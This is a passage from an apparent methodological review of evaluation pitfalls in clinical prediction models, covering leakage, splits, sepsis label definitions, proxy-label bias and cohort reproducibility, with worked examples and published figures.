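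Filtering by event time alone did little harm in this experiment. A model trained that way came within 0.012 of the model trained on available records. This is only weak reassurance, because the features counted records and ignored their values. Including a pending thyroid result too early added only the fact that staff had taken a sample, which they already knew. A model that uses the values could gain more from the leak.

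Backdated diagnoses are common in published work. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the stay's diagnosis codes alone and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. Among the most influential codes were brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. They also reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from MIMIC, starting with those most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used its diagnosis codes as features, although MIMIC's documentation warns against this. Ramadan and colleagues did not measure how much the codes inflated each study's results. They recommend selecting data by the time the record system stored it, and note that coders add even the "present on admission" flag afterwards.

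Other features can also leak the outcome. A model of deaths in intensive care used the total length of stay, which is unknown until discharge, as an input. Its developers found this in an audit and replaced their earlier results in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026).

### Labels that arrive too early

Labels also have availability times, which matter when a model uses past labels as inputs. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audited four datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a public set of forecasting tests. In one, a model predicts how a Reddit user's posts will be spread across forums. Simple methods that reuse a user's past labels had often beaten neural networks on these tests.

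The auditors found that each label in the Reddit data describes only the fifth day after its date, not the following week as the documentation states. A prediction made on 1 March is therefore for 6 March, and the benchmark gives the model the correct answer immediately afterwards. When the model predicts 7 March on 2 March, it already has the true figures for 6 March, which makes a difficult forecast easy.

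Two other datasets, on music listening and cryptocurrency trading, had the same fault. When Wang and colleagues held each label back until the day it described was over, methods that use past labels lost between 3% and 17% of their score. Their lead over methods that use only the raw activity nearly disappeared on two datasets and reversed on the third. On the cryptocurrency data, the leading model fell from first place to seventh. The fourth dataset, on trade between countries, gives all of a year's trade the same timestamp, so models received the whole year's figures before predicting them. A program that added up those figures scored a perfect 1.000, but only 0.855 when it was limited to figures from earlier years.

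### Records that identify the patient

Hospital data often have one row per patient per hour, so a random split puts the same patients in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well by recognising people, as it did with the voice recordings that Datta and Miranda Soberanis audited. The effect was worse when they used the recordings to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease. A random split gave an R², the share of variance the model explains, of 0.105, while keeping each person's recordings on one side of the split gave −0.037, slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone.

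*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) introduces an identity audit, which measures how recognisable patients' records are before anyone trains a prediction model. The audit pairs a record with a later record from the same patient, and with a record from a different patient at that same later hour of their stay. Hendel then tests how well a classifier can tell the two kinds of pair apart for patients it has not seen. If nothing in the records identifies the patient, the classifier can only guess, so its expected AUROC is 0.5.

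On hourly records from 40,336 intensive-care stays, the classifier scored 0.916. Hendel then filled the gaps by carrying forward each patient's last measured value, a common step in preparing hospital data. The score rose to 0.993 because the repeated values link rows from the same patient. If staff measure a lactate of 3.7 at hour 10 and do not repeat the test until hour 30, every row in between contains exactly 3.7. Two rows that share several such values almost certainly come from the same person.

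Hendel next trained models to predict sepsis in the following 12 hours. Hendel trained some on data that included other hours from the test patients and the rest only on data from other patients, then scored them all on the same test rows.

| Treatment of gaps | Test patients also in training data | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Left as gaps | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.887 | 0.740 |
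| Apparent gain | 0.163 | 0.046 |

Carrying values forward uses only past data, so it is not leakage in itself, and it helps with new patients. But when the same patients are in both the training and test data, the benefit appears more than three times as large as it really is, which can lead a team to choose the wrong method. Carrying values forward beat filling gaps with a regression model by 0.079 when patients were shared, but the two methods were level when patients were kept apart.

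Recognising a patient helps only if the model has learned something about that patient's label. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at hour 40. If hour 31 is in the training data with the label "sepsis within 12 hours" and hour 30 is in the test data, a model that matches the two rows can get the test label from the training row. Hendel repeated the experiment using only a test patient's earlier hours whose 12-hour windows had already closed. The patient had not developed sepsis by then, so those hours all had negative labels and did not reveal the test label. The advantage of sharing patients disappeared, although the records were just as recognisable.

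The identity score is therefore a poor guide to how inflated a result will be. It was 0.955 for ship movements, where sharing units added only 0.019 to AUROC in a related experiment. It was 0.946 for intensive-care records with values carried forward for up to six hours, where sharing units added 0.057. The score is useful for showing which preparation steps to check.

### What the clock reveals

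Hendel's timing audit uses a classifier to predict which of two records from the same patient came first. The classifier scored 0.718 on the intensive-care data, and 0.634 when given only how often staff had taken each measurement. In the sepsis task, a model given just the hour of the stay and those counts, with no clinical values, reached an AUROC of 0.761 on new patients. Adding the clinical values raised the AUROC to 0.779.

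The hour and the measurement counts are available at prediction time, so using them is not temporal leakage. But a hospital that bought a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.76 would probably assume that the model had learned something about blood pressure and lactate. Staff take more measurements when they are worried, so the model's predictions may reflect that concern. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes this point about clinical records in general. Restricting a model to information available at prediction time is necessary, but it does not establish that the model can give a warning before clinicians suspect anything.

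The hour can also leak the label if engineers build the dataset badly. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case, in which records of septic patients run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while records of other patients run to discharge. A row from late in a stay is then more likely to belong to a patient without sepsis because of where the engineers stopped each record.

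### Splitting by unit, date or site

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to training data in the same way as the patients in clinical use will. This means deciding what will be new when the model is in use:

| What will be new | Split | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient or machine | By unit, with all of a unit's records on one side | A sepsis warning for people the hospital has never treated |
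| The date | By date, training only on records and labels available before it | Next month's symptoms for patients already under observation |
| The place | By site, leaving out whole hospitals | A model that another hospital wants to buy |

Repeating a test does not help if the data were split by the wrong unit. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. Averaging over many random splits of the segments makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure performance on new people. Sometimes arithmetic alone reveals the problem. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system that reads rescue signals from a drone, with a reported accuracy of over 99%.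 Its developers had filmed six people and tested on a random 10% of the data. Holding out even one person would have taken about 17% of the data, so the test set could not have consisted only of people the model had never seen, and its accuracy on new people is unknown.

A split by date is often the most realistic, but it can put the same unit in both the training and test data. A hard drive that runs from 2022 to 2026 has records on both sides of any date in between. Hendel split records of hard drives and home loans at the date by which 80% of the records had accumulated, and found that 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records on both sides. Training on the test units' earlier records still raised AUROC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for loans.

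Whether the same unit can appear in both the training and test data depends on the use. A data centre that wants to predict which of its current drives will fail can learn from their past records. But it cannot learn from labels it does not have yet, and in Hendel's experiment every record of a drive that eventually failed had the label "failure", including records from long before the failure. A team that wants a result for new units at a later date has to split by date and then remove from the test data any unit that is also in the training data, as Ramadan and colleagues did with patients. Such a test leaves out returning patients, whom a real hospital would also treat.

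Neither split gives much information about performance at a different hospital. Hendel's sepsis data came from two hospital systems, and training on other patients from the test patients' own system, rather than only on the other system, raised AUROC by 0.054 to 0.080, depending on how the gaps were filled. A score from new patients at the same hospital would therefore be several points too high for a new hospital. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only two systems, and Baygin and colleagues warn that leaving out whole sites gives very uncertain results when there are few sites.

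Some statisticians object to making the split by person a general rule. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Max Little argues that when a study has few people and they differ a lot, leaving a person out can remove part of the pattern the model needs, so the score comes out too low. That is a fair warning about small studies, but a random split of records doesn't measure performance on new people, because it tests the model on people whose other records were used in training. In the same article, Gaël Varoquaux agrees with Saeb and colleagues that a model for new patients should be tested on people left out of training, and adds that a model for following known patients should be tested on their future measurements.

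Little's other point is harder to answer. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can score well by detecting age. Splitting by person will not expose this, because the healthy people in the test data are also younger than the patients.

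## Labels whose definition varies

A well-designed split gives a fair estimate of how well a model predicts its label, but the label may not match what a doctor means by sepsis. Hospital records have no field for whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers write a rule that infers it from other entries, and several reasonable rules exist. Yan, Gustad and Nytrø (2021) found labels based on diagnosis codes, clinical criteria and notes about antibiotics across nine studies of models that read clinical notes (*Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning*). Two models can therefore both "predict sepsis" while doing different tasks, and a difference in their scores may come from the rules rather than the models.

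### How a rule produces a label

Researchers most often use Sepsis-3, a definition that dates from 2016. A patient meets it if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA score rises by at least two points. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives points for poor function in each of six organ systems. Software can't read a doctor's suspicion, so it looks for what doctors do when they suspect an infection. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, labelled intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, in these steps:

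1. They found each blood culture and the start of each course of antibiotics, ignoring one-off doses.
2. They paired a culture with a course of antibiotics if the culture came no more than 24 hours after the antibiotics, or the antibiotics no more than 72 hours after the culture.
3. They took the earlier time in the pair as the moment when doctors suspected an infection.
4. They searched from 24 hours before that moment to 12 hours after it for the first time the SOFA score was two points above its starting value.

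This gives two times, and Sepsis-3 does not specify which of them is the onset of sepsis. Published studies have used the organ failure, the suspicion of infection, and whichever came first. The choice also affects who is in the data, because Cohen and colleagues left out patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. Three invented patients show the effect, with times in hours since they entered:

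| Patient | Organ failure | Suspicion of infection | Onset if organ failure counts | Onset if suspicion counts | Onset if the earlier event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 12 | Left out | Left out |
| C | 2 | 14 | Left out | 14 | Left out |

An alarm for patient A at hour 10 is four hours early by one rule and an hour late by the other two.

In the real records, the number of intensive-care stays with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on how the researchers defined onset. To predict sepsis six hours ahead, they trained boosted trees (in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of those before it), a neural network for sequences, and a Cox model (a standard statistical model of the time until an event). The first three rows of the table give the models' AUROCs. For the last two rows, the researchers applied the strictest exclusion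 rule to every definition. That rule leaves out anyone for whom either event occurred in the first four hours, so only patient A would remain.

| Definition of onset | Exclusion rule | Boosted trees | Neural network | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | Its own | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspicion of infection | Its own | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Earlier of the two | Its own | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
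| Organ failure | Strictest | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspicion of infection | Strictest | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |

With each definition's own exclusions applied, changing the definition changed a model's AUROC by up to 6 points, while changing the model changed it by 1 to 5. The Cox model came last under every definition, but its AUROC on the easiest definition (0.844) was higher than the best model's on the hardest (0.829). If two teams had published those two results separately, a reader would probably have chosen the Cox model.

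When the rerun used the same exclusions throughout, the gap between the easiest and hardest definitions shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for the boosted trees, from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model. The Cox model's best score was then 0.795, well below the boosted trees' worst. Much of the apparent effect of the onset definition therefore came from which patients were in the data. Patient C's case suggests why. If onset is defined as the suspicion of infection, the model has twelve hours to "predict" sepsis in someone whose organs are already failing.

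Other choices in the label rule made less difference. Widening or narrowing the search for a SOFA rise changed the number of patients a lot but hardly affected the scores. Counting cultures of samples other than blood lowered every model's score under every definition. The study used one hospital's records and three models, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

Most published work doesn't let readers check how its labels were computed. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 studies and found that the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some researchers had removed patients without sepsis to balance the data. Two of the studies applied the Sepsis-3 definition to the MIMIC-III database, but one found 1,840 cases and the other 570. Of the 21 studies that computed their labels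 by rule, 19 did not publish their labelling code.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so researchers also need a rule for choosing when in their stay to compare them with septic patients. Sixteen of the 22 studies gave no details of this choice. One team had compared septic patients at onset with other patients at discharge, when most are well enough to go home. Its model's performance dropped drastically after the team switched to comparable moments in the stay.

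### One model, three official definitions

A hospital can't avoid the problem by adopting an official definition, because sepsis has several. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They trained it on their own hospitals' patients, using Sepsis-3 labels, and ran it for almost six months without showing the scores to clinicians. They then compared its scores on 198,494 hospital visits with three definitions. Sepsis-3 is used mainly for research. SEP-1 is the basis of quality reporting to Medicare, the US public insurer, and requires signs of both inflammation and organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

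| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% |

The fourth column is roughly the model's average precision over all levels of recall. A model that guessed at random would have a score equal to the share of visits with sepsis. The balanced threshold gives the best compromise between recall and false alarms.

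The model separated septic patients from others best under SEP-1, but its alerts were right more often under Sepsis-3. Precision depends on how common the outcome is, and AUROC does not. The relationship is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

precision / (1 − precision) = [incidence / (1 − incidence)] × [recall / false-positive rate]

Under Sepsis-3, incidence (the share of visits with sepsis) was 2.9%, so the odds of sepsis before an alert were 0.029 / 0.971, or 0.030. Recall was 82.4% and the false-positive rate (the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert) was 19.3%, a ratio of about 4.3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.129 after an alert, which is a precision of 11.4%.

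If the same ratio applied under SEP-1, where the odds before an alert are 0.012, precision would be 4.9%. The model did better because it ranked these patients more accurately, but it would have needed a ratio of nearly 11 to match its precision under Sepsis-3. AUROC does not depend on incidence because it compares septic patients with the others however few there are. Incidence does not explain all the differences in precision, however. The Adult Sepsis Event was more common than SEP-1 sepsis, but the model's precision was lower for it because the model ranked those patients less well.

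Staff would have to check about 9 patients to find one with sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and about 15 by SEP-1. The ward, patients and model are the same, but Sepsis-3 yields more than twice as many cases, and many alerts that are false under SEP-1 must be correct under Sepsis-3. A vendor and a hospital could correctly quote an AUROC of 0.94 and a precision of 11.4% for the same model, but mislead readers who assumed that both figures used the same definition.

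Even after choosing a definition, researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes, using the Sepsis-3 definition throughout for 31,951 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% when they took the highest score before onset as the prediction for the whole stay, but 0.62 and 4% when they judged every score separately.

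### Labels built from a doctor's orders

A label is circular when the rule behind it uses the same information that the model receives as features. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon, orders a lactate test at 12:05 and a blood culture at 12:20, and starts antibiotics at 13:00. A rule that dates sepsis from the suspicion of infection puts the onset at 12:20, when the culture was ordered. A model that has learned that lactate orders often precede sepsis raises an alert at 12:05, and the evaluation counts it as a correct warning 15 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected an infection and learns nothing from it. Deleting the antibiotics feature, as an engineer would to fix an ordinary leak, does not solve this, because other orders reveal the same suspicion.

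The first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, had this fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its developers identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. They also included the antibiotics feature. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

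Wong, Otles and colleagues at Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, using a label based on clinical criteria. They reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised alerts on 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said that the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. But hospitals were buying the model to warn them of sepsis, and a label that dates onset from when the doctor acts can't measure how much warning the model gives.

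Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at the timing directly, in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the first version three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
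| Those also before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, a precision of 5% is about what random alerts would achieve.

Some of that fall has a less damning cause, which is that predictions made before treatment are made earlier, when the model has fewer data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened without any reliance on doctors' orders, though the model was still no help before doctors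 had acted.

Epic released the second version in 2022, and it performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before a septic patient's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

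Dutta and colleagues' results were less reassuring. Before the first order for a culture or intravenous antibiotics, the second version's AUROC was no lower under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event and slightly lower under SEP-1, but before the first lactate order it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3. They nevertheless state in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

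The comparison with cultures and antibiotics is weak evidence for that conclusion. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics and had already dropped predictions made after that time, so excluding predictions made after those orders removes very little. The lactate test is a more informative check because it is not part of that timing. But the fall in AUROC to 0.75 may overstate the problem. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. If most of them were ill enough for a doctor to order a lactate test, they would be harder to tell apart whatever the model had learned. At the four health systems, counting only predictions before the lactate order lowered AUROC by no more than 0.02.

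Laboratory values can also make a label circular. The SOFA score uses measurements that most sepsis models receive as features, so a model may partly relearn the scoring rule. Moor and colleagues calculate that a Sepsis-3 label can depend on measurements up to 96 hours old, and they suspect that separating the data used for the label from the data used for prediction would leave too few patients. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much this circularity inflates results. One team in their review had clinicians label patients by questionnaire instead, which makes the circularity less direct, although clinicians look at the same measurements when they decide.

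Alerts can also create labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert will count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because all four health systems were acting on the alerts. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small, but those hospitals were already acting on the old model's alerts, which could have inflated the earlier share too.

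### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for one that is harder to measure. The Sepsis-3 label in hospital records is a proxy because it covers only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is labeled "no sepsis", so a model's alert for that patient would count as a false positive, even though alerts about missed cases are especially useful.

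The label can also come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians written summaries based on eight real cases of sepsis and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the label four hours ahead would be three hours behind the clinicians. The study used only eight cases, and the real gap may be smaller because reading a summary is easier than judging a patient on a busy ward.

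Labeling sepsis from diagnosis codes takes less work than reviewing records, but the codes miss most cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports that reviewers who read the records found sepsis in 4.1% of one set of hospital patients in 2019. Codes that name sepsis identified 1.0%, and adding codes that imply it raised the figure to 1.4%. Even if every coded case was genuine, the codes found only about a third of the patients with sepsis.

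A proxy label that missed cases at random would mainly weaken a model. The damage is greater when the gap between the proxy and the real outcome differs between groups of people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of this. It examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The model predicted each patient's future health costs, because costs are in every insurer's records and sicker people generally cost more.

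Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the model accurately predicted its label, cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care, and the model had learned this pattern correctly. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

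The researchers then trained new models on the same features with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the company that made the algorithm, which reproduced the bias in its own national data. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut one measure of the bias by 84%. Changing the label did not require changing the learning algorithm, and testing accuracy on cost would not have revealed the bias.

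### Rules that change over time

A label rule can also change while a model is in use, or partway through its training data. For example, the way hospital staff assign diagnosis codes shifts over time. In the United States, growing awareness of sepsis and payments that rise with the severity of illness have led hospitals to code it more diligently, according to *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*. The specific codes for severe sepsis and septic shock date from 2002, so training data from before and after that year would label the same illness differently.

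The direction of the error is hard to guess. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* compares three ways of counting sepsis from 2009 to 2018. Incidence rose by 2.8% a year when measured by clinical data in the electronic records, but fell by 2.9% a year when measured by codes that imply sepsis and by 4.0% a year when measured by codes that name it. A model trained on the codes would have learned that sepsis was becoming rarer, while the clinical data showed it becoming more common.

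Clinical criteria also change. In October 2025 specialists released SOFA-2, an update of the score used in the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Under SOFA-2, clinicians can assess breathing with a fingertip oxygen sensor instead of a blood sample, and the threshold for low urine output depends on the patient's weight. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to the records of 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection.

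| Result | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Sepsis under both scores | 45.17% |
| Sepsis under the new score only | 6.84% |
| Sepsis under the old score only | 3.54% |
| No sepsis under either | 44.45% |

The two scores agree for about 90% of patients. However, about 13% of the patients with sepsis under the new score did not have it under the old one, and 7% of those with sepsis under the old score lost the label. Among patients with sepsis under both scores, the hour of onset differed for 39%. If a hospital updated its SOFA code mid-year, one column would contain two kinds of label, indistinguishable unless someone had recorded the change. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores until experts have validated new criteria. They did not train models to predict sepsis, so the effect of the change on such models' scores is still unknown.

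Labels that people assign by looking at an example have the same weakness. Online workers confirmed ImageNet's image labels, such as "bow tie". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They showed workers a grid of candidate images, asked them to select those that contained the object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each image. The researchers then used three different rules for accepting images.

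*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested existing classifiers on three new sets of images, chosen by how often workers had selected each image for its category. Average accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test set when the new images matched its estimated selection rates, and about 3 points lower when at least 70% of workers had selected each image. It was about 2 points higher when the new set contained the images that workers had selected most often. The image source, categories and classifiers were the same each time, so a stricter agreement rule was enough to turn the loss into a gain. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, just as the boosted trees stayed ahead under every definition of sepsis onset.

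## Who is in the data: cohort boundaries

Cohen and colleagues compared definitions of sepsis onset and found that much of the difference in scores disappeared when they excluded the same patients for every definition. The choice of patients is separate from the choice of label, and it can change a score as much as a better model would.

### The parts of a cohort

A prediction model's cohort definition has five parts. The entry rule determines which patients enter the cohort and when, and exclusions remove some of them. The prediction time is when the model must make its prediction, and the follow-up window is the period afterward in which an outcome counts. The last part is how to handle incomplete follow-up, when patients go home or move to another hospital before the window ends.

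Suppose 2,000 adults enter a hospital's wards from its emergency department in a year. Sepsis begins in 80 of them within four hours, in 90 during the next 48 hours and in 30 later. Four hours after admission, the model predicts once for each patient whether sepsis will begin in the next 48 hours. The 80 who already have sepsis need no prediction, so the cohort has 1,920 patients and 90 cases. Of these patients, 200 leave during the 48 hours without sepsis, and the engineers label them "no sepsis". The table changes one of these choices at a time.

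| Change | Patients | Cases | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,920 | 90 (4.7%) | |
| Entry: add 8,000 emergency patients whom doctors sent home, 10 of them cases | 9,920 | 100 (1.0%) | Easier to rank, because most of the new patients are clearly well |
| Exclusions: drop 300 patients already on antibiotics, 40 of them cases | 1,620 | 50 (3.1%) | Harder, because the cases that doctors had noticed are gone |
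| Prediction time: 12 hours after admission | 1,880 | 55 (2.9%) | More data on each patient, but the fastest cases are over |
| Follow-up: the rest of the stay | 1,920 | 120 (6.3%) | Harder, because some cases are days away |
| Incomplete follow-up: drop the 200 who left early | 1,720 | 90 (5.2%) | Harder, because many of the healthiest patients are gone |

In the fourth row, 40 of the original cases begin before the new prediction time, and five later cases fall inside the new window. A paper could describe any of these cohorts as "adult emergency patients", and none of the choices is wrong in itself, but they lead to different results. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both of the first two rows, the model would have a precision of 16% in the first and 4% in the second.

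The last two parts matter a lot in real records. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts which diseases will first appear in a patient's record after discharge. Its sepsis data covered 35,423 MIMIC-III hospital stays that included intensive care. A sepsis diagnosis followed within 30 days of discharge in 2.7% of them, within 90 days in 4.7% and within a year in 6.5%.

The records contained another completed hospital stay within the year for only 6,985 of those stays. Chen and colleagues labelled the rest "no sepsis", although some of those patients may have died at home or gone to another hospital. Among the stays with a return, the share with sepsis was 33%. The true rate is probably between 6.5%, which misses sepsis treated elsewhere, and 33%, which covers only people who returned to hospital and were therefore more likely to be ill. Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues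 (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, call the handling of such patients a key decision in developing a model.

### Easy cases raise the score

The entry rule had a large effect on the AUROC of 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues reported for Epic's second sepsis model under the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues left out 8,995 visits shorter than an hour but kept the emergency patients whom doctors sent home, who made up 68% of the visits. They also reported results for each type of visit:

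| Type of visit | Visits | With sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.19 |

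The remaining 1,397 visits were obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis.

The overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC for any group of admitted patients because most of its pairs compare patients from different groups. The 5,832 visits with sepsis and 192,662 without make about 1.12 billion pairs. In 52% of them, the septic patient was admitted from the emergency department and the other patient was sent home. These pairs are easy to rank, since only the septic patient was ill enough to need a bed. Just 15% of the pairs compare two patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the comparison the 0.75 measures. For the overall figure to reach 0.89, the model must have ranked roughly nine in ten of the pairs from different groups correctly.

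Triage categories show the same pattern. The AUROC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom nurses classed as less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care.

The right figure depends on where the hospital will use the alerts. If they appear for everyone in the emergency department, the test data should include patients who go home. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should expect a figure closer to 0.75. That figure is low partly because doctors have already used the obvious signs of illness to decide whom to admit, which leaves patients who are harder to tell apart. The patients who went home have the highest AUROC in the table but the lowest area under the precision-recall curve. Only 374 of them had sepsis, so even a good ranking puts many patients without it near the top.

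Half of the patients with sepsis in this cohort met the Sepsis-3 definition within 4.1 hours of arrival. The four-hour exclusion for early cases that Cohen and colleagues used would therefore remove almost half of them if applied from arrival at these hospitals.

### Cohorts that nobody can rebuild

Readers can allow for these choices only if researchers describe them fully. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the cohorts for all 38 experiments in 28 studies that had predicted deaths from the MIMIC records, working from the published descriptions. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was more than 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The biggest gap was in a study that reported 10,202 patients, where the rebuilt cohort had 21,969.

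The "half" makes the published descriptions look slightly better than they were, because seven of the 38 cohorts could hardly have differed in size. Four experiments used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and three drew a random sample of a stated size. Of the other 31 rebuilt cohorts, 17 differed from the published count by more than a quarter, and 16 of those were larger. The original researchers had probably applied exclusions they did not report. Some had also used an older version of the database, but Johnson and colleagues regard the differences between versions as minor.

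One study reported that 3.3% of patients died within a year of discharge, but the rate in the rebuilt cohort was 29.8%. Johnson and colleagues think the original researchers excluded patients who died in hospital but did not state this rule, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. Other rules were ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean the patients in that unit's beds or the patients under that service's care, and the two groups are not identical. A rule such as "at least one heart rate observation" was much easier to reproduce than "excluded patients missing data".

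Similar size is weak evidence that two cohorts contain the same people. Johnson and colleagues count one study, described in detail in a PhD thesis, among their most faithful reconstructions. The original had 10,066 patients and the reconstruction had 10,696, but the death rate was 17.0% in the original and 6.4% in the reconstruction, so either the patients or the definition of the outcome must have differed.

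Johnson and colleagues then trained boosted trees with the same list of features on every rebuilt cohort. For deaths in hospital, the AUROC ranged from 0.790 to 0.982. The lowest came from a cohort of septic patients and the highest from an experiment that used data from the entire stay, including the hours before death. Because the method was the same throughout, the range reflects the cohort and the prediction time. The four published results on the fixed set of 4,000 patients ranged only from 0.818 to 0.860, and it is reasonable to attribute those differences to the models.

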